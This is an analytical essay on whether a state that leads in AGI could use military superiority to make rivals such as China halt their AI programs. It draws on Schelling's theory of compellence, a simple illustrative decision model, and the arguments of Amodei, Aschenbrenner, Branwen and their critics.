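# Could military superiority from AGI force rival states to give up their own AI programs?

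## What it takes to make a rival state stop building AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some strategists hope that the first state or coalition to build it could turn its lead into military superiority, and that other states would then stop building their own. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen asked advocates of racing to build AGI what they would do if they beat China by a year. China would then know that AGI was possible and would rush to build it too. Branwen asked whether the winner would spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, seeking a United Nations ban backed by air strikes, buying China off with a share of the technology, or doing nothing while its own economy grew.

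In this section, the leader is the state or coalition that is ahead in AI, and the rival is the state it wants to stop. A halt means that the rival verifiably stops developing AI beyond a stated level. The leader can try to destroy what the rival has built, or it can try to get the rival's government to give it up. How much the leader can do by force alone depends on how superior it is, and writers on the subject mean quite different things by superiority.

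### Degrees of superiority

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many experts expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It matters to the military argument because AI progress could speed up. AI systems that do AI research could help build better successors, which would do that research better still. Through this feedback, called an intelligence explosion, a state with a short lead in AGI might gain a long lead in weapons. Rendall and colleagues also mention the usual objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

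In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. He describes it as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in a critique of the AI race by Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis). It is hard to say what would qualify. In an online discussion of the concept led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one reader suggested that the American atomic bomb of 1945 might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

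*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds a time condition to the definition of this advantage. The holder must secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and be able to keep that position indefinitely. The paper identifies the main obstacle as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Several states have this capability, and no state has the advantage while others can still do it unacceptable harm in return. To remove that danger, the leader would need a first strike that destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, or defenses that can stop whatever survives. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that any AI could provide this.

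"Robust military superiority" is a weaker and vaguer phrase. It comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its own supply chain and limit adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, which would limit their compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI). It would then use AI to become militarily superior, while offering the benefits of AI to every country that supported it. Holdouts would eventually be better off accepting the offer than facing a superior enemy, and would agree to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei does not say outright that they would stop building AGI, but it is hard to see how a state could give up that competition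 while still building AGI, its strongest means of winning.

Amodei's phrase seems to describe a weaker position than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, though Mateusz treats the two as the same. A state with a decisive strategic advantage can take what it wants without anyone's agreement. Amodei's coalition needs only to be strong enough for the rival to prefer the bargain, so the rival still has a choice and could choose badly or refuse out of fear. Mateusz's own discussion allows for a leader in this weaker position. It might be sure of eventually winning a war, but with sizable losses, or it might have a much stronger negotiating position without being able to dictate the result. Such a leader has to influence the rival's decision.

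### Deterrence and compellence

The standard account of how threats affect such decisions is from the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence is meant to keep another state from starting something, while compellence, as Schelling called it, is meant to make another state stop or undo something it has already started.

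Deterring a state differs from compelling it mainly in who has to act first. A driver who parks across a road deters another driver by leaving him to decide whether to collide. To make a parked car move, a driver has to approach too fast to stop, but leave its owner just enough time to get out of the way. Similarly, a state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, and if the threat works, the mines never go off. To compel, it usually has to start something, such as a blockade or a bombing campaign, and keep it up until the target gives in. It therefore needs a punishment that it can itself endure for that long.

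Compellence also needs a deadline, since without one the target can put off complying forever. Schelling noted that the deadline must leave enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. A rival eighteen months from AGI would readily agree to wind down its program within two years, because it could build AGI first. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. Explicit deadlines were rare, because leaders in a crisis like to keep their options open. A deadline can be implied, as long as the rival believes there is one.

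Complying with a compellent threat is more visible than yielding to deterrence. A state that is deterred does nothing, and it can say that it never meant to act. China, for example, never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Taiwan. But the Soviet Union could hardly claim in 1962 that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. A government that visibly gives in may suffer politically at home and abroad.

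A government that gives in to one demand may face another. In Schelling's example, a man with a gun orders another to move back a mile, and the order works only if the other believes that no demand for a second mile will follow. Schelling noted that once the missiles had left Cuba, the United States might have decided it wanted the antiaircraft batteries removed too. Every threat therefore needs an assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not be harmed anyway. Deterrence mostly provides this assurance without further effort, because each day that passes quietly confirms the promise, whereas the target of compellence has to comply before it can find out whether the promise will be kept.

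Sechser also mentions a psychological reason, that people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. The American record fits the view that compellence is hard. Matthew Cebul and colleagues, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), cite Art and Cronin's review of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy. None succeeded completely, and failures outnumbered qualified successes. A list of prominent cases probably makes compellence look less effective than it is, since a threat that works at once tends not to become a famous crisis.

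The Soviet Union did remove its missiles from Cuba, which Schelling attributed partly to luck and partly to the demand itself. The American government knew exactly what it wanted, the Soviet Union was able to comply, both sides could judge how quickly it could do so, and there was a reasonable way to check. Over Vietnam a few years later, the United States may not have known which kinds of North Vietnamese help kept the Vietcong guerrillas going, or how far the North controlled them. It was demanding a result, and it is easier to dispute whether a result has been delivered than whether missiles have been shipped out.

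### Why a demand to halt is compellence

Schelling thought that a threat meant to stop something already under way was much like compellence, because the target has to change its behavior and someone has to decide when. In selecting cases, Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if it demands a material change in the status quo, so a demand to reverse a decision that has had no material effect does not qualify. China's 1950 warning that American forces should not cross into North Korea is excluded because Washington had approved the crossing but no troops had yet crossed. By the same rule, warning a state not to build AGI is deterrence if it has no program or has only decided to start one, while demanding that it end training runs and shut down working data centers is compellence.

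The United States could make both kinds of threat to China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so a warning against starting a crash program would be deterrence. But Chinese companies already train advanced models, and a demand that they stop would be compellence. Branwen's scenario suggests that deterrence, the easier of the two, would not be possible for long. The leader gains its superiority by building AGI, and news of this sets off the rival's own crash program. That program would already be running by the time the leader had new weapons to threaten with, so the leader would have to make the rival give it up.

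The rival may also reject the leader's description of the threat as deterrence. Sechser notes that scholars disagreed about American threats against China in the 1950s. Some classed them as deterrence in defense of Taiwan, while critics answered that, from Beijing's point of view, the threats forced China to accept the division of its own country. A limit on the rival's AI while the leader's AI keeps improving would invite the same complaint, even if the rival had not yet reached the limit.

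It is also hard to define exactly what the rival must stop. Schelling observed that some activities, such as sending spy planes over a border, can be banned clearly enough by telling a state not to do them "at all." A ban on supporting insurgents is much less clear, because that activity is complex and hard to observe. AI development looks more like support for insurgents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, met this difficulty when it studied mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is the claim that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's study, uses the example of a new model that is better at programming. Such a model is probably also better at AI research, even if nobody intended that, so it is unclear what a ban on automated AI research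 would cover.

A halt also has to last. The Soviet Union had to remove its missiles from Cuba once, whereas a state that stops its AI program has to keep it stopped. Schelling thought that a state making this kind of demand needs a pledge, a hostage, or a threat it can repeat. If the leading state's superiority lasts a year, it can repeat its threat only during that year.

### The rival's choice in numbers

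A simple model brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. It has six terms, and since the decision is the rival's, each of them stands for what the rival believes:

- *V* is the value to the rival of finishing its program.
- *A* is the value of the rival's position if it halts.
- *d* is the chance that the leader detects continued work.
- *p* is the chance that the leader then carries out its threat.
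- *s* is the chance that this ends the program.
- *L* is the other losses that the leader inflicts.

Suppose the rival carries on. The chance that the leader both detects the work and acts on its threat is *d* times *p*. If that happens, the rival loses *L* for certain, and with chance *s* it loses the program as well, which was worth *V*. Its expected loss is therefore *d* × *p* × (*s* × *V* + *L*). Halting is the better choice when

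*A* > *V* − *d* × *p* × (*s* × *V* + *L*)

The value of the rival's situation after a halt must exceed the right-hand side. Let *V* be 100 and *d* be 0.9 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *s* | *L* | The rival halts only if *A* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader will probably not act | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 82 |
| The leader will probably act | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 | 28 |
| Will probably not act, double losses | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 73 |
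| Will probably not act, double losses, program sure to end | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100 | 64 |

When *p* is 0.2, doubling the losses lowers the bar by only 9 points, because the rival sees an 82 percent chance that it will never suffer them. Each extra point of punishment therefore lowers the bar by less than a fifth of a point. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers it by 54 points. Detection matters in the same way as the leader's willingness to act. If the leader would probably act (*p* = 0.8) but the rival can hide its work well enough to bring *d* down to 0.3, the bar rises from 28 to 76.

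A rival that expects subjugation after a halt, with *A* at 10, refuses in all four situations. Even if it were certain that the leader would act, with *s* at 0.5 and *L* at 50, halting would have to be worth more than 10 for the rival to prefer it. The easiest way to move such a rival may be to raise *A*, as Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI does. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the strategic effects of AI, goes further in AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* and argues for pressuring a rival only towards outcomes that would also be good for it. In his stylized payoffs, winning a contest for dominance is worth 100, losing it is worth -100, and mutual security is worth 95 to each side. With *A* at 95, *s* at 0.5 and *L* at 50, the rival halts if it sees a chance of more than 5 percent that the leader will catch it and act. Drexler's figures rest on his belief that AI can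 make defense dominant, which many strategists would not accept.

MIRI's conditions for a working deterrent correspond closely to variables in the model. The threatening state must be able to detect violations (*d*), be willing (*p*) and able (*s*) to act on them, and inflict harm that outweighs what the target hopes to gain (*L* against *V*). MIRI is doubtful about *s*, because it expects sabotage to delay an AI project more often than end it, and even more doubtful that *L* can outweigh *V*. If a government thinks that AGI will decide whether it dominates or submits, *V* is enormous. If *V* is 1,000 and *L* stays at 50, even a leader that will probably act (*p* = 0.8) gets a halt only if *A* exceeds 604, which is 60 percent of *V*, up from 28 percent before. MIRI's conditions don't include *A*, although MIRI names assurances about sharing benefits as a subject for further work.

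The model assumes that the rival's government acts like one person calculating which option is better. Schelling warned against taking that assumption too far, because the people most frightened by a threat may not be the ones in charge. He thought that Hitler could not be coerced and that some of his generals easily could, but the generals' plot against him failed. The model also includes only two options for the rival. It leaves out a preventive attack, which is meant to stop another state from growing stronger later, not to head off an imminent assault. Patell and Guest's paper is about how the United States might keep frightened adversaries from choosing that option.

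Military superiority from AGI would most directly affect *s* and *L*, because a stronger leader can destroy more data centers and do more damage elsewhere. The other terms may not rise. Whether the leader would carry out its threat depends on its willingness to start a war and, if the rival keeps its second-strike capability, on the risk of nuclear retaliation. Detection depends on what spies, satellites and inspectors can find. *A* may even fall, since Cebul and colleagues argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so.

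Suppose *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.5 and *L* is 50. The value the rival expects from halting, *A*, must then reach 64 for it to halt, so a rival with an *A* of 40 refuses. If new weapons raise *s* to 1 and *L* to 100, the threshold falls to 28, and the rival halts if its *A* is still 40. But if the rival has concluded from those weapons that halting would leave it at the leader's mercy, and its *A* has fallen to 20, it keeps building.

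## The case that superiority would make rivals give up

A rival that fears what would follow a halt may keep building even if the leader is much stronger. People who expect rivals to yield think the leader can change this calculation. It can offer something valuable in return for a halt, and its lead can make the rival's program look hopeless. Amodei has described the offer most fully. The best-known argument about the lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

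### The entente bargain

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself. He thinks it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. He therefore wants democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world." He uses "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" and pictures it as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data center.

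In Amodei's entente strategy, the coalition offers the benefits of AI to "a wider and wider group of countries" that support its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become more isolated, until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world."

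The coalition's lead can make the bargain easier to reach by reducing what the rival expects to gain from finishing its program. In the last numerical example above, before the leader gained its new weapons, finishing was worth 100 to the rival, and it halted only if its position afterwards was worth at least 64. If the rival now concludes that it will always be behind, so that finishing is worth only 40, that minimum falls to about 15, and even a modest share of AI's benefits might be enough. The lead has this effect only if AGI that arrives second is worth much less than AGI that arrives first. A government that wants AGI for protection, not dominance, may value a late one almost as highly.

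Amodei hopes that democracies could turn their superiority into a durable advantage, and perhaps into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. He calls the strategy his current guess and expects it to be very difficult and to require "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick."

Another part of the same essay makes the bargain harder for an autocrat to accept. Amodei wants democracies to use their better AI to "win the information war" inside autocracies. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia, and says "dictators are powerless to block or censor" it. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an analysis in the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes the benefits of AI as an inducement for autocracies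 to stop competing, after which democracies would turn the same technology against them. Ordinary Chinese people might gain a great deal from the bargain, but the Communist Party would decide whether to accept it, and by accepting, the Party might let in the technology that brings it down.

### Later versions of the bargain

Amodei has since become more cautious about whether rivals will yield. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that the United States had to stay ahead of China while also guarding against the dangers of its own AI. He had a guess about how to do both but warned that "it may be futile."

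In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that if democracies slowed their AI development, autocracies would carry on, because AI was too valuable and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a slowdown. "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop," he wrote. This doesn't strictly contradict the entente strategy, because he was discussing a mutual slowdown, not an ultimatum from a coalition that had already pulled ahead. But when he described what a predominant coalition could do, he wrote of defending itself, containing autocracies and limiting their abuses of AI, all of which it could do without the autocracies' agreement.

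Amodei expects chip controls to slow autocracies for a few years at most, because autocracies will eventually make their own chips. Democracies could spend some of this time building AI more carefully and still finish comfortably first. The feedback loop in AI research might then keep them ahead.

Parts of the essay would worry Beijing more than the 2024 version did. Amodei wants democracies to equip their intelligence services with AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He also suggests that, once powerful AI exists, autocracy may be "simply not a form of government that people can accept." A government that reads this is unlikely to believe the coalition would leave it alone if it halted its AI program.

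In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* revived the bargain by proposing a coalition that would make joining steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so. Members would share chips, chipmaking equipment and the economic benefits of AI, and would defend one another. They would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression, a large concession for a government that relies on it. Amodei thought a country three years behind in AI might be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

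"Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei wrote. If it did not, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression." He still hopes that rivals will yield, but he no longer relies on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That seems right about his aims, but in 2024 he expected the holdouts to accept the bargain eventually, whereas by 2026 he had a plan for those that never would.

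### A settlement from strength

Aschenbrenner calls for a halt more explicitly. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, he predicts that superintelligence will provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a one-year lead in AI would mean a lead of at least ten years in weapons.

He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By his estimate, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, all of which the Iraqis could understand.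 If AI speeds up progress tenfold, a lead of two or three years would create a gap of the same size.

Aschenbrenner also expects robots to build factories and more robots, so the leading country would soon outproduce its rivals as well as outthink them. He believes even a nuclear arsenal would not protect a country that had fallen behind. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

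The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons win battles, but poorer evidence that the weaker side gives in before the fighting starts. The United Nations had given Iraq until January 15, 1991, to leave Kuwait, and Iraq let the deadline pass. Saddam Hussein may not have known how badly the war would go, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the rival knowing how badly a war would go for it.

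Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer its rivals a deal once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." In his view, China and other adversaries would then understand that they had lost and would have no option but to negotiate. They would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the arrangement. He thinks no other approach has been shown to work.

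He doubts that a treaty between equals would last. If a few months' lead can be decisive, each party could gain an enormous advantage by secretly restarting its program, and each would fear that the other was about to do so. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s avoided this problem because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could become dominant by cheating. A large American lead might also solve it, since a state that cheated would have to close the gap before it gained anything. This would work only as long as the United States kept its lead.

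Aschenbrenner wants the offer to prevent a last-ditch attack on the Western program, so the offer must come after the rival believes that it has lost but before it decides to attack.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want different things from the rival. Aschenbrenner wants China to give up superintelligence but would let it keep its political system. Amodei wants holdouts to give up competing with democracies, and since June 2026 membership has also required giving up AI-powered repression. But members share chips freely under his latest plan, so a country that joined might end up with more AI than before. Neither version of his proposal explicitly requires rivals to halt their AI programs.

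Aschenbrenner's demand is narrower and easier to define than an end to competition, and the guarantee of noninterference addresses Schelling's worry that one demand will lead to another. But accepting the demand would still leave China permanently dependent on American restraint, without the technology that Aschenbrenner himself considers decisive in war.

### The argument in steps

If we take Aschenbrenner's demand as the goal, the two men's arguments combine into one with six steps:

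1. A democratic state or coalition reaches AGI or superintelligence well before its rivals.
2. It turns this lead into much better weapons, and builds enough of them before the rivals catch up.
3. The rivals' governments see that they are hopelessly behind and cannot change this.
4. The leader offers them a share of AI's benefits, and perhaps a promise to leave them alone, if they give up their programs.
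5. They prefer this offer to carrying on.
6. They halt, and the halt lasts.

Both men argue that the first step could happen, but only with the right policies. Amodei says China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. Aschenbrenner is less confident, because he thinks China could build power plants and data centers faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. The lead would therefore depend on much better security at American AI companies.

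Aschenbrenner argues for the second step at length. Amodei mostly assumed it in 2024 but has since given reasons for it. In his example, a country with 100 million artificial geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million for other work.

The third step gets much less attention. Aschenbrenner writes that adversaries will "know they won't win", but doesn't explain how they would find out. The leader could publish its scores on AI benchmarks, but these would be weak evidence of whether it could win a war. Demonstrating its best weapons would be more convincing, but would also show the rival what to defend against.

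The fourth step is a policy the leader can choose, but its government has to want a settlement even when it is winning. The fifth step matters most, and both men largely assume it. They reason that a government with no chance of winning will take the best deal available. This is plausible for a government that cares mainly about prosperity and trusts the leader's promises, but much less plausible for one that expects to fall from power if it gives in.

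For the sixth step, Aschenbrenner relies on the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation and Amodei on the hope of a durable advantage. All six steps must succeed, so the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is fairly convincing. To use an invented figure, if each step had an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the sequence would have about a 26 percent chance.

Mateusz found that most advocates of racing don't get as far as the later steps. They recommend reaching powerful AI before the rivals do and say little about how to use the advantage, with Amodei as a partial exception. Mateusz also identified four claims behind the case for racing:

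- AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Racing for it is the best policy even if rivals react badly.

Advocates usually debate the last of these and treat the other three as background. None of the four is a claim that a rival would agree to halt its AI program.

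### Disarmament without a bargain

A leader with good enough weapons might not need the rival's agreement. This idea came up in November 2024, in a discussion of Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article critical of the race, on the online forum LessWrong. Branwen had asked there what the winner of an AI race would do next, the challenge that became *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. One commenter, who was not a China hawk and admitted to guessing at what they believed, suggested that China hawks were assuming AGI would let free nations "disarm China without the messiness of millions of deaths."

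The commenter's first example was a swarm of tiny robots that would melt all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In a later version, the weapon would also destroy China's long-range weapons. This is a large but necessary addition, because China could still retaliate with missiles if it lost only its chips. The commenter had no doubt that American national-security officials would use such a weapon if they had it. As evidence of their imagination and will, the commenter cited Stuxnet, the computer worm the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, but accepted that it had not stopped the program. Branwen replied that a president would find such an attack far harder to order than the commenter supposed.

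The commenter thought China would not fight back if it suddenly found its long-range weapons gone, and pointed to Iran's failure to respond to Israel's campaigns against the Iranian allies Hamas and Hezbollah. But Iran had launched about 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024. Aschenbrenner cites their interception as a sign of what missile defense can do, so the attack is better evidence that a superior state can survive retaliation than that its rivals will not retaliate.

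The commenter also thought that AI favors the leader more than nuclear weapons do. A handful of bombs is enough to deter an attack, so a country that got them late could still deter one. AI keeps improving, and a leader might be able to stay far enough ahead forever. If so, it could disarm a rival again whenever the rival rebuilt.

Disarming the rival by force would make steps four and five unnecessary, so the rival would not have to trust anyone. But it would require far more capable technology. The leader would have to find and disable almost every missile and large data center at about the same time, including hidden ones, without killing many people. The robust military superiority Amodei describes could fall well short of that.

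It also requires secrecy, which conflicts with the openness the bargain needs. The commenter defended the hawks' silence about their plans by saying that surprise and ambiguity are valuable in war. They are, but a rival will not accept an offer out of fear of a weapon it has never heard of. A leader that wanted to keep both options would have to reveal enough to frighten the rival without showing it how to protect its forces.

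### Officials, analysts and companies

Many more people want the United States to win the AI race than have argued that China would then give up its own AI program. Obsolete reported that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The recommendation is an official endorsement of acquiring AGI, but it doesn't cover what China should do afterwards.

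Analysts who support an American project doubt whether even the first step is secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examined what a national effort to build superintelligence would require and found that China, the main competitor, had the talent, the energy and, for the time being, the chips to compete seriously. Most advanced AI chips came from Taiwan, and a project that used existing supply chains risked putting compromised Chinese components into its most sensitive data centers. Moving production to the United States would take years, which the country might not have. Amodei's coalition would face the same problem in securing its own supply chain.

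The entente strategy has had some support among security analysts. Amodei took the name from a then-forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND, and he said the paper laid out roughly the same plan. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, wrote in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that it was gaining ground in national-security circles, where some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China."

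Weaker versions of this argument are common in the technology industry. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a critical essay, collects several. Alec Stapp, of the think tank the Institute for Progress, wants America to win so that free societies can defend themselves. This requires the United States not to fall behind, but it doesn't require China to stop. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, contrasts a future in which America and its allies spread the benefits of AI with one in which authoritarians use it to expand their power. That resembles Amodei's carrot, without an explicit stick. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that, for the investor Marc Andreessen, the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves dominance and the West does not. The article also describes companies using the race with China to argue for policies as different as export controls and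 lighter regulation, so someone's support for winning may be weak evidence of what they expect to happen afterward.

Amodei therefore seems to be the most prominent person still defending something close to the whole bargain, and so far governments have not taken the steps it depends on. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* against events up to May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on track. But democracies had formed no coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls on chips. A month later, Amodei was still urging governments to tighten those controls and form the coalition.

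## The case that superiority would not be used or would not suffice

A state that became far stronger than its rival would still have to decide how to use that strength. Branwen doubts that any government would take the steps needed to stop a rival's AI program for good. Tegmark thinks the leading state would lose control of its AGI before it could take those steps. Other critics accept that AGI would bring better weapons but doubt that these would make a rival halt its program.

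### Then what?

Branwen's challenge began as an online comment, which Larks (2024) reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Branwen was responding to remarks about China by the physicist Steve Hsu. He understood Hsu to mean that China was content to let Americans do the expensive pioneering work and then copy the results more cheaply, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did with Tesla, rather than race to AGI itself. The United States would therefore probably win, since no one else was racing, but by a year or two at most.

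Winning the race to AGI would then end China's complacency. A public demonstration would prove that AGI can be built and reveal a good deal about how. Other governments could imitate the first system or steal it, and they would feel they had to hurry. In Branwen's scenario, Xi Jinping declares a national emergency and China has its own AGI about a year later, so the country that got there first has that year to turn its lead into something lasting.

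Hsu disagreed with this picture of China. In a clarification also included in Larks's post, he wrote that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI and superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, describes a position between these two views, in which AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If Hsu is right, an American victory would shock China less than Branwen supposed, but China might also catch up sooner, leaving the leader less time.

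### Four options and a stopgap

Branwen lists four things the leader might do with its year, mostly as questions, and explains his doubts about some more fully than others.

The leader could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale. This is the easiest of the aggressive options because it need not kill anyone and the leader can deny it. Branwen objects that sabotage only delays those projects, and the leader must then use the delay to achieve something permanent. He thinks the United States and Israel failed to do this after Stuxnet.

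The state leading in AGI could not get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs or approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, because China can veto any Security Council resolution. The leader would have to attack a nuclear power without UN approval.

The United States could share its AGI with China, or license it, in return for China giving up its own program. Branwen gives no argument against this, and it resembles Amodei's bargain. But access to a working AGI would help China build its own. The United States could reduce that risk by keeping the system on its own computers, but China would then depend on a service that Washington could switch off.

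The leading state could also take no action against China and enjoy a year of economic growth at 10 percent or more. Having an economy a tenth larger would not force China to halt its AI program, and China would have its own AGIs by the end of the year.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen also argues that people who advocate a race may privately favor one of the harsher options, but they will not be in charge when the time comes. He expects governments to settle for "some other, easier, stopgap solution." Their incentives favor delay. An attack risks immediate war, and the president who orders it takes the blame, while the harm from waiting comes later, perhaps under a different president. If the leading state has twelve months to act, waiting one more month never seems to do much harm, so its government can keep waiting until the time runs out, as Branwen thinks American governments did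 with North Korea for three decades.

Milder measures sometimes work when the other side believes harsher ones may follow. In October 1962 Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba over air strikes, and within a week the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. Kennedy was also preparing an invasion, and Khrushchev had reason to think he might order it. A mild measure against a rival's AGI program would similarly need a believable threat of a harsher one behind it, and Branwen argues that such threats are hard to believe.

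Branwen argues that an AGI's advice is useless, however clever the system is, if its owner refuses to carry out every plan that would work. He calls it unserious to reply, as some advocates of racing might, that the AGI itself will find a way out. He thinks the heads of the Manhattan Project should have confronted the same problem once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb program. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan for keeping the American monopoly was a nuclear attack on Moscow, which nobody was going to carry out.

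This reply holds only if the AGI finds nothing new. The AGI might, for example, invent a way of verifying a halt that both sides could trust, which would allow a treaty that isn't possible today. But a government can't rely on such an invention when deciding whether to race.

### An attack without casualties

In the LessWrong discussion of Garrison Lovely's article on China hawks, Branwen also argued that the United States has historically had robust military superiority over many countries that it did not want to have nuclear weapons, and that some of them built the weapons anyway. American leaders weighed the drawbacks of using their superiority and decided against it.

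The commenter who defended the hawks replied that if AGI made possible a weapon that could disable China's AI chips and long-range missiles at once, a president would no longer have to weigh millions of deaths.

Branwen replied that even a bloodless attack of this kind would be an open act of war and a humiliation that no major power would accept. He thought that if China did this to the United States, Americans would react far more strongly than they did to Pearl Harbor or September 11. He expected countries that feared such an attack to announce beforehand that they would treat it like an invasion or a nuclear strike. He also complained that the commenter had added missiles to the weapon's targets only after hearing the problems with the first version.

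In the model from the first section, this is a dispute about *p*, the chance that the leader carries out its threat. Suppose the rival believes that the leader's weapons would certainly end its program (*s* = 1) and do a great deal of other damage (*L* = 100), with *V* at 100 and *d* at 0.9 as before. If the rival sees only a 5 percent chance that the leader would use them, it halts only if *A* exceeds 91. If it sees an 80 percent chance, it halts if *A* exceeds −44, so it would accept even a very bad settlement. Even weapons that are certain to work would therefore achieve little if Branwen is right that the people who would have to order their use are unlikely to do so.

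The commenter asked Branwen whether he thought a year was too short to build such a weapon, or that no president would use it. Branwen did not clearly choose, although the two objections need different evidence. His examples are wars that would have brought heavy losses, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do with a reliable option that carried few losses. China's anger would also matter less if it had no weapons left to retaliate with.

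The commenter left a larger gap, because a president would need to be almost certain that the weapon had found every warhead, and the commenter did not explain where that certainty would come from. If China had 600 warheads and the weapon missed one in twenty, 30 would be left. The commenter also said there were good reasons to expect AGI to change the balance between attack and defense in ways that nuclear weapons had not, but did not give any. Until someone describes a weapon that meets these conditions, Branwen has the stronger argument about what governments are likely to do.

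Branwen also saw a contradiction in campaigning publicly for an arms race. If surprise matters, advocates should keep quiet, as Einstein did when he wrote privately to warn Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Branwen had heard that at least five Chinese translations of *Situational Awareness* were circulating. Advocates who need public support, on the other hand, should explain how the race is supposed to end. The commenter agreed that such discussions should be held in private.

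Some more explicit planning has appeared since. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The possible measures range from espionage and cyber operations to strikes on data centers, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Stokes thinks the milder ones might be fairly safe, writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026).

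This only partly answers Branwen. Stokes is considering a China that has reached AGI first or is about to, whereas Branwen asked what the United States would do after winning. An exercise also postpones the decision itself.

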